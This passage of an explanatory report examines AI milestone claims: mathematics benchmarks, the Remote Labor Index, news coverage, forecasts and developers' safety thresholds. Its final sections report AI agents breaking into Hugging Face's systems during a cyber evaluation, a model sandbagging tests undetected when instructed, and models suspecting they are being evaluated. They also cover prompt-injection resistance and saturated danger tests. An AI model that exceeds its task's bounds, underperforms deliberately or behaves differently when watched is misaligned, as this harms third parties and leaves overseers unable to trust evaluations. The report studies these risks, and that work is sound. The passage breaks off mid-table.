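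*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the companies' internal efforts in February vastly outperformed their public models, but outsiders could not see how. The organisers therefore accepted only publicly available models in the second round, in June. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the rules. Google and Anthropic did not enter. Theory suggests that silence can hide a poor result, but either company may simply not have wanted to take part.

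In the second round, 30 expert referees marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each proof and could ask for minor or major revisions, as they would for a journal. Howlett reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, depending on whether proofs with small errors count. A harness built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could also consult Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. The models also produced a great deal of worthless mathematics, which readers would not see if a company published only its successes.

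The third round, in October, penalised wrong answers so that systems would have a reason to submit nothing when they had no proof. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the entrants and links to the prompts, code, logs and referees' reports. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof (2026) reported these results:

| System | Problems solved in June | Problems solved in October | Cost in June | Cost in October |
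|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, the academic harness | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | $3,200 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model, tested directly | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $117 | $36 |
| Humanize, a harness using Kimi K3 | did not enter | 0 of 10 | – | about $2,000 |

The problems were new each time, so the gains from June to October could partly reflect easier questions. Ten problems are also too few to measure an improvement of two with any confidence. But the October problems had solutions of up to 12 pages, compared with about five in February, and each was solved by at least one system. These results make it hard to argue that the leading models' success in mathematics comes mainly from leaked answers.

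The ProofCouncil harness solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost about 50 times as much. Per solved problem, it cost about $210, compared with about $5 for GPT-6 Astra. Readers told that AI solved nine out of ten problems would need to know which system was meant.

The open-weight result is the most striking sign of a gap between performance on famous tests and performance on new problems. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on a composite index of benchmarks when it came out in July, yet every proof that Humanize submitted contained major errors. The difference between none and seven out of ten is far too large to be luck. Referees judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put Kimi K3 at least seven months behind at its release. Epoch AI had estimated in May that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about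 four months across general benchmarks.

One possible reason is overfitting to the well-known benchmarks. Another is that the composite index covers many skills besides mathematics, and Kimi K3 may be good at those. The test also ran the model with only one harness, and some of the failed proofs might have succeeded with a better one. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

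The referees graded exposition and citations as well as correctness. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average mark for exposition. Mathematicians complained of the same faults in OpenAI's own releases, but here independent referees checked every proof for them.

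First Proof had no outside funding in its first round. By the third, it was receiving money from the American military research agency DARPA, Google's charitable arm and several other funders, as well as unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. This funding is a reason to watch how the organisers choose problems and set the rules, though the published logs and reports would make it hard for them to favour a donor unnoticed.

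### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems on a fixed budget

First Proof uses problems that a human has already solved. Testing AI on unsolved problems requires choosing them before knowing which ones it can solve. Epoch AI tried this with an earlier collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems. *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the collection as something of a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. The collection contains only problems whose answer is an object that a computer can check, such as a graph or an algorithm.

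This rules out most of mathematics, where the usual task is to prove a general statement. Only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, and most of the others were general proofs that would not fit the format. Automated checking is also unreliable. Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July because its programs might not have recognised a correct solution.

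Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark that requires a complete proof in Lean. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The choice reflects his taste, and seven of the problems concern one topic, Sidon sets.

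Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers, the newest from 2022. The proof checker is separate from the computer the model uses, so the model can't tamper with it.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. With so few successes, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and these results alone are weak evidence that it is better than the other four.

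Further attempts strengthen that conclusion. Adamczewski and Bloom reran GPT-6 Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and different settings. It again solved the two problems it had solved originally, one in all six attempts and the other in all four, so neither success was a fluke. It also solved three more, two of them in only one attempt out of three. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them.

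In one of the extra solutions, GPT-6 Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It did so during the official run because Epoch AI had calculated its spending at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, mistakenly allowing it about $550 per problem. At the correct prices, the solution cost $405, which was above the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. With the higher limit, the score would have been three out of 68, or 4.4%.

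On three tests of research-level mathematics, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, seven of the ten in First Proof, and 3% of those on Bloom's list. All three scores may be accurate. FrontierMath problems require a short answer that somebody already knows, First Proof problems require a proof that somebody has already found, and problems on Bloom's list require a proof that may not exist in any form a computer can yet check. The scores differ because of difficulty, not overfitting, but they show that a near-perfect score on one test is a poor guide to performance on another.

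### Why a public model's score differs from the headlines

The true success rate behind OpenAI's announcements could be higher or lower than 3%, because the two cases differ in several ways that would not all shift the rate in the same direction.

The model re-tested is often not the one that produced the original result. OpenAI credited its ten August results to an internal version of Astra, presumably close to the one Epoch AI tested. The October papers came from a stronger, unreleased system. A low score for GPT-6 Astra therefore helps someone decide whether to pay for it, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI had internally a month later.

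The amount of computing matters too. The Navier–Stokes proof used vastly more than Epoch AI allowed, but Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the average October result used an amount similar to that limit. The computing budget alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI succeeded so much more often.

Proving a result in Lean can take much more work than proving it in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. The Lean version had to include a full proof of a deep earlier theorem that the paper could cite. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, so a test that accepts only Lean proofs would have missed more than half of them. GPT-6 Astra may likewise have found correct arguments for problems on Bloom's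 list that it could not formalise within $300.

The fixed list makes the biggest difference to costs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens for its ten August solutions would cost $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. GPT-6 Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice as high, which makes about $400 per solution. Epoch AI's two official successes cost even less, at $218 and $247, but it also paid for 66 failures, and including those raises the cost to about $10,000 per solution. Including all the extra attempts raises it to about $44,000.

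Success rates also depend on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement with the October release, where OpenAI reported results on about 9% of the problems it posed. The problems were different, so this is not a proper re-test, but one would expect a large fall when a company moves from a carefully chosen set of problems to thousands of them.

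Bloom's list offers a fairer check on the October release, because he drew it up before anyone knew which problems would be solved. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark (25%) were listed as solved. Five were solved in Epoch AI's own attempts, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. If at least seven of the other 12 came from that release, the unreleased model solved at least 10% of the list, more than three times GPT-6 Astra's official score.

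Within six weeks it was clear that the 3% was not the limit of AI's ability, but the product on sale did not match the October headlines. The benchmark will become harder to interpret as the new solutions enter training data, though Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest.

### How many famous problems AI has solved

The widest check of this kind counts results instead of assessing individual models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

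Selective reporting cannot explain the result, because no company chose this list to show off its model, and the 68 problems that are still open remain visible even if developers hide their failures. The count is strong evidence that the wave of announcements in 2026 reflects a real and very large change in what AI can do.

It is much weaker evidence about any particular system. The results came from different models with different amounts of computing and human help, and many of those models were not on sale. Developers probably also put more effort into the best-known problems because they have the most to gain from solving them, as OpenAI's decision to assign its agents to the Millennium problems suggests. AI may therefore have solved a smaller share of equally difficult but obscure problems.

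### How large the gaps are

The studies measure different things, so their gaps cannot be combined into one figure. Where researchers compared the same models on old and new questions, the unexplained drops in score were mostly a few percentage points. The gap between a public model and the best announced result is much larger.

| Study | Design | Size of the gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues, ImageNet | Same models on old and newly collected photographs | 11 to 14 points, of which about 4 remain after correction | Lower on new photographs; ranking almost unchanged |
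| Zhang, Da and colleagues, GSM1k | Same models on old and newly written arithmetic problems | Up to 8 points; near zero for leading models | Lower on new problems for some model families |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks that developers report against ones they do not | 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress; not significant | Slightly higher on reported benchmarks |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Review of 138 difficult tasks and a search for memorised answers | Faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the test; memory may have added up to 6 points for GPT-5.2 | Faults lower scores and memory raises them |
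| First Proof, third round | Ten unpublished research problems with expert referees | 9 and 7 of 10 for the two systems above, 0 of 10 for the open-weight entrant | Supports the leading models; far below Kimi K3's benchmark rank |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 open problems, one attempt each at $300 | 3% for GPT-6 Astra, against 25% solved by anyone within about two months | Public model far below the best announced results |
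| djbinder | Count of solutions among the 100 most-discussed open problems | 32 in six months, against at most four in any earlier year | Supports the headlines about AI as a whole |

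## What the public and policymakers learn from milestone claims

Few people outside the field will read a re-test. Most learn about AI from the news, where many stories begin with a company's announcement. They then decide what else the system can probably do. Even an accurate announcement can mislead them, because a headline may drop a qualification or the test may not have measured what they care about.

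### From announcement to headline

On the day in March 2023 when OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam result, Forbes ran a headline saying that GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar. Branford and Kraft use this headline as an example of how journalists pass on test scores. The percentile was already too flattering because the comparison group was weak, and the headline also wrongly described the test takers as lawyers, when most are law graduates who have yet to become lawyers.

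Some of the best measurements of how exaggeration gets into the news come from health research, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. About a third of the releases contained a stronger claim about cause and effect than the article did. When a release exaggerated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Some of that difference may arise because press officers and reporters are prone to exaggerate the same findings. The team found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

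If AI news works the same way, much of its exaggeration starts with the developer. The effect could be weaker, because reporters may trust a company less than a university, or stronger, because AI announcements often come without a paper that reporters could check.

Studies of AI news have mostly counted topics and sources rather than exaggerations. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen later concluded that coverage "often takes claims about what the technology can and can't do" at face value (quoted in Baack et al.). *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that workplace uses and product launches similarly dominated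 coverage in 3,560 articles from 13 Brazilian outlets.

Other research is less critical of journalists. Magalhães and Smit analysed AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to Baack and colleagues, they concluded that reporting does not necessarily fuel hype, since the newspapers treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as open to dispute. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) covers 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Media attention rose tenfold, and the stories associated AI more closely with danger. Companies would be unlikely to choose that theme for their publicity, but a story about a dangerously powerful system can also exaggerate what the system can do.

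These findings are compatible, because a reporter can quote a company and still check its claim, and many of the quoted claims may be true. None of these studies counted how often stories repeat a test score without the conditions under which it was obtained, which would be the most direct measure of credulity. Journalists have exposed some of the worst cases, including Watson's unsafe cancer advice and the missing credits in OpenAI's mathematics papers of August 2026.

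Reporters looking for independent comment may have few experts to choose from. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* cites a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Several of the best-known AI scholars have worked for the companies whose results reporters ask about.

### What people infer from one success

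Someone who reads that an AI system passed the bar exam has to guess what else it can do. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux studied such guesses in laboratory experiments for *Human Learning about AI* (2024). Participants judged an AI system by how hard its tasks are for humans. They treated success on a task humans find hard as strong evidence of general ability, and failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence of general weakness.

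A person who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones, but an AI system may prove an olympiad theorem and then miscount the letters in a word. An olympiad medal will therefore lead people to expect too much of the system, and a silly mistake will lead them to expect too little. Dreyfuss and Raux also found the second effect outside the laboratory, among users of a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it seemed less like what a person would say than an equally unhelpful one.

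When people overestimate AI models, a more capable model can do more harm than a weaker one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people predict an AI system's answer to one question from its answer to another, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. People may trust a model on a question it will get wrong because it answered a related, impressive question correctly, whereas they avoid using a model that is obviously weak.

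These experiments used individual questions and answers, not headlines. They are good evidence about the direction of people's errors, but they do not show how many people who read that GPT-4 "passes the bar exam" came to believe it could do a lawyer's job, or for how long.

### Whether the tests support the claims

Readers would make fewer mistakes if every test came with evidence of what its scores mean. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often tests include such evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for new language model benchmarks. An AI model screened the papers first, then 29 experts selected 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

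About 78% of the papers defined the ability that they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some other results bear more directly on the inference from a score to real work:

| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Offered any evidence that the test measures the intended ability | 53.4% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
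| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, was the contest that developers cited most often in 2025. Bean and colleagues point out that students take it without a calculator, so the contest's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

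The reviewers counted good practices without re-testing any models, so the review does not show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. A test can work well even if its creators never demonstrated that it does. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat subjective. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The sample consists of conference papers, most of which never appear in a press release. Still, for most of these benchmarks, anyone claiming that a high score means success in practice could not have cited the benchmark's own paper as proof.

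### The Remote Labor Index

One way to check such claims is to give AI systems work that somebody has already paid a person to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Most came from professionals on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each project includes a written brief, the client's files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 projects private to keep them out of AI training data.

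Three human evaluators compare each AI system's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. These were mostly low-priced and together made up 1.2% of the total value. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the deliverables to be of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. One incomplete video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

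Three months after Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced their olympiad gold medals, the AI systems on sale were still far from able to replace freelance designers. Anyone who had taken the medals as a sign that these systems were about to do so was wrong.

The gap then closed quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
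| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

Part of the early rise came from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the index's own harnesses originally gave models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the summer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of its rivals, because its prices were higher. The first scores were therefore probably too low, but measuring by how much would require running the 2025 models under the 2026 conditions. The better set-up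 cannot explain the whole rise, since GPT-5.5 passed only 6.3% of the projects with similar help.

The latest jump is harder to attribute to test conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, luck could move the 41.3% by about six points either way, far less than the lead. Between the same two versions, Claude's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, rose only from 65.6% to 74.2%. A reader who followed only the exam would have missed most of the improvement in paid work.

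### Two ways to misread the index

News stories about the index have erred in both directions. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented the first results as a "reality check" and reported that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks. That was accurate for the projects tested at the time. But the original paper also compared the systems with each other, and newer models generally did better than older ones even when both failed. Readers who took 97% as a lasting failure rate were badly out of date within about a year.

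The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* overstated the breadth of a later result. The index behind that result excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that needs conversation with a client or team, and it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It also contains a lot of animation, design and other visual work, which AI models have done less well than writing. The share of freelance jobs that AI could complete in mid-2026 may therefore have been lower or higher than 16%.

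The number itself was sound. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explained that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, which gave a provisional rate of 16.1%. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Its final rate of 15.8% implies that it passed three of them.

A different test of paid work could have produced a different headline. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, while GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark. Brand and Burnham write that GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations, consist mostly of research and writing, and include all the necessary information. Both scores measure how often AI does at least as well as a professional, so a reporter could accurately have written either that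 AI matches professionals most of the time or that it almost never does.

Attractive results can also mislead people who do not look closely. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators. People who see only a demonstration video are less able than either to judge the work, because they cannot open the files.

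A model can score highly on isolated projects and still be unable to do a whole job. Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models earned 65% of the available marks. The marks include partial credit, so the models did not necessarily complete 65% of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a small company with unusual work, but most employers would also distinguish a good draft from a finished product.

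### Forecasts that were too low

People who distrust milestones can also underestimate progress, and so can professional forecasters. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to be 12.7% by June 2022. It was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a third test, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

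Forecasts of the olympiad were further off. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. One surprise cannot prove that a low probability was unreasonable, but the same groups also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Contamination might explain a little of the surprise on those benchmarks, but it cannot explain the olympiad result because the olympiad problems were new.

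The forecasters may have made these mistakes because they expected the slow progress of earlier years to continue. There is no evidence that distrust of publicity was the cause. Still, anyone who dismissed the early announcements as hype would have made the same error, and probably a larger one.

Experts have also inferred too much from milestones. Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 using deep learning, and the win made the method famous. In 2016 he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, predicting that deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing. Part of his mistake was to treat one measurable task, reading an image, as most of a radiologist's job.

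### What this means for policymakers

Officials often need to know when AI will be able to do most human work, and the answers they get depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. A minister who hears only one of these dates could easily plan for the wrong problem. Some of the 69-year difference makes sense, because businesses can take a long time to adopt a technology that works, but rewording a single question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

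The predicted dates also shift between surveys. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before, and the estimate for full automation moved by 48 years. Both surveys predate the olympiad medals and the solutions to famous open problems.

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of choosing one forecast, and to decide in advance which observations would change a plan, such as an AI system completing software projects that take people several weeks. They also warn that yearly assessments could be too slow. The Remote Labor Index supports that warning, since an official who checked it in October 2025 and again a year later would have missed the jump to 41.3% by a few weeks.

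## Effects on safety thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, and a developer that believes a model has reached one is supposed to add safeguards before going further. A distorted measurement could therefore do more harm in a threshold decision than on a leaderboard. The conditions for a wrong threshold decision are well documented, but there is no public evidence that a developer has made one because it was chasing a milestone. That link remains an inference from incentives and dates.

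### From an ability to a safeguard

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, a developer usually starts by naming an ability that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make a biological weapon. It then tests for that ability. For example, it might have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% of the unaided group and 40% of the aided group succeed, the model has made a large difference, and the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough.

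The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and it sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

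GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried about contamination, it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

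OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures that followed the designation: isolated test environments, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI had to work out much of this as it went along. Its framework required it to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that it had not yet specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue.

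Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework adds a safety margin. For each critical capability level, the company runs "early warning" tests with an alert threshold, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the level. A model that reaches it needs tighter security, and the company reviews a written safety argument before releasing the model widely.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to reduce to a test score. Since a revision in February 2026, it has relied more on published risk reports and less on a promise to hold back a model. One risk it covers is AI that greatly speeds up AI research. To look for such a speedup, Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, using the method of Ho and colleagues, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. If the index starts to climb faster, AI may be doing more of the research.

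By Anthropic's figures, its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year on the index up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which puts it about five months ahead. The index cannot show how much of the extra progress came from AI's help, more computing or good human ideas. It also gives a late warning, since it rises only after faster research has produced a better model.

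### Danger tests that no longer rule anything out

A low score on an easy test of a dangerous ability is good evidence that a model lacks that ability. A near-perfect score removes the developer's reason to think the model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because a real attack is usually harder than the test. As models improve, developers get fewer reassuring scores and have to rely more on judgment.

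In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release) reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of whether it could do AI research on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. These employees knew the work well, but their employer wanted to release the model.

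Independent testers have the same difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that the older set of tasks behind this measure has mostly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR staff Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

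Saturation leads to a wrong decision only if a developer treats the lack of an informative test as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI instead tightened its controls on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. Contamination is also less worrying on a danger test than on a public benchmark, because leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, which makes the developer more cautious.

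The pursuit of milestones is probably a minor cause of saturation in dangerous-capability tests. Training that helps a model reach public milestones in mathematics and programming may also make it better at attacking software, but in that case its test score rises because it has become more capable of such attacks.

Tests of good behaviour also saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. On a newer test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, although the score rose by less than four percentage points. Large changes in safety, in either direction, are easy to miss when scores are near the top of the scale.

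### Effort spent on milestones and on danger tests

A danger test can also give false reassurance if the developer puts less effort into it than into a milestone. The tokens for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost roughly $6.5 million at public prices. That is at least several hundred times the computing cost per attempt in Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do original AI research, which was thousands of dollars at most. That test is one of the most relevant to self-improvement.

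This comparison is extreme because it sets one of the most expensive milestones against an outside group's test. A fair comparison would need the budgets of the developers' own danger tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* compares how many tokens two models used but gives no total cost, so we can only infer that a general elicitation gap exists. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 do show that elicitation can change a result a great deal.

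The right budget for a test for dangerous capabilities depends on who might cause the harm. A few thousand dollars per attempt may be realistic for a small criminal group, while a hostile government could afford as much as OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. For AI self-improvement, the relevant user is the developer, which can use entire data centres and its best engineers. A test of self-improvement should therefore use resources comparable to those of the developer's largest projects.

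Some tests of dangerous abilities do receive serious effort. OpenAI tested Astra's cyber abilities with the level of access it gives trusted security specialists, because the ordinary version refuses many requests. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to have Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, and Willison quotes a prompt that included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The project was both a publicised achievement and a test of a dangerous ability. When a milestone requires a dangerous ability, pursuing it can reveal a risk that a cheaper test would have missed.

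Developers also have good reason to be cautious about larger tests of dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. A test that draws out a model's full ability to attack needs a very secure environment, and a developer without one may have to choose between a weak test and a risky one.

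### Who gains from a low score

A developer gains from a high score on a public benchmark, but a high score on a danger test can mean delay and expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that its new monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covered. In the week after OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by a further 59.2%.

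But the total hardly changed, because teams made up about 85% of the decline by moving to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Crossing the threshold hurt work on Astra much more than it hurt the company as a whole, which weakens the incentive to avoid it. A high danger score can even be good publicity. OpenAI sells security tools, and its customers may read "Critical" as a sign that Astra is very good at finding flaws.

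Competition can also push developers to weaken safeguards openly. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI added a provision saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. A developer that uses this provision does not need to distort a test, because it can accept the result and lower the requirement.

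Vague thresholds also let a developer avoid the consequences of crossing them. After the Hugging Face incident, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its Critical threshold, although OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if finding an unknown flaw, escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view in the article was that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

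This is the closest thing to a documented wrong decision, but one serious incident doesn't clearly meet the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". There is also no evidence that a wish for publicity influenced the rating. However, the incident shows that a model can do a great deal of damage before it meets the highest threshold as written.

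A model may also lower its own scores by *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when OpenAI instructed it to. Because Astra was following instructions, this finding does not show whether it tends to sandbag.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how capable it is, so this finding applies only indirectly to capability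 thresholds.

The 96% is difficult to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary use. If it nearly always does, it cannot tell tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests may be representative. Good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence if the model rarely has this suspicion in ordinary use, because it can then tell the two apart. Suspicion also distorts the results only if the model acts on it. But a developer that wants to rule out sandbagging now has to show that its model was trying, which it did not have to do for older models.

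### Results that come before the safety report

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but they can announce a milestone months earlier. For Astra, the public learned things in this order:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
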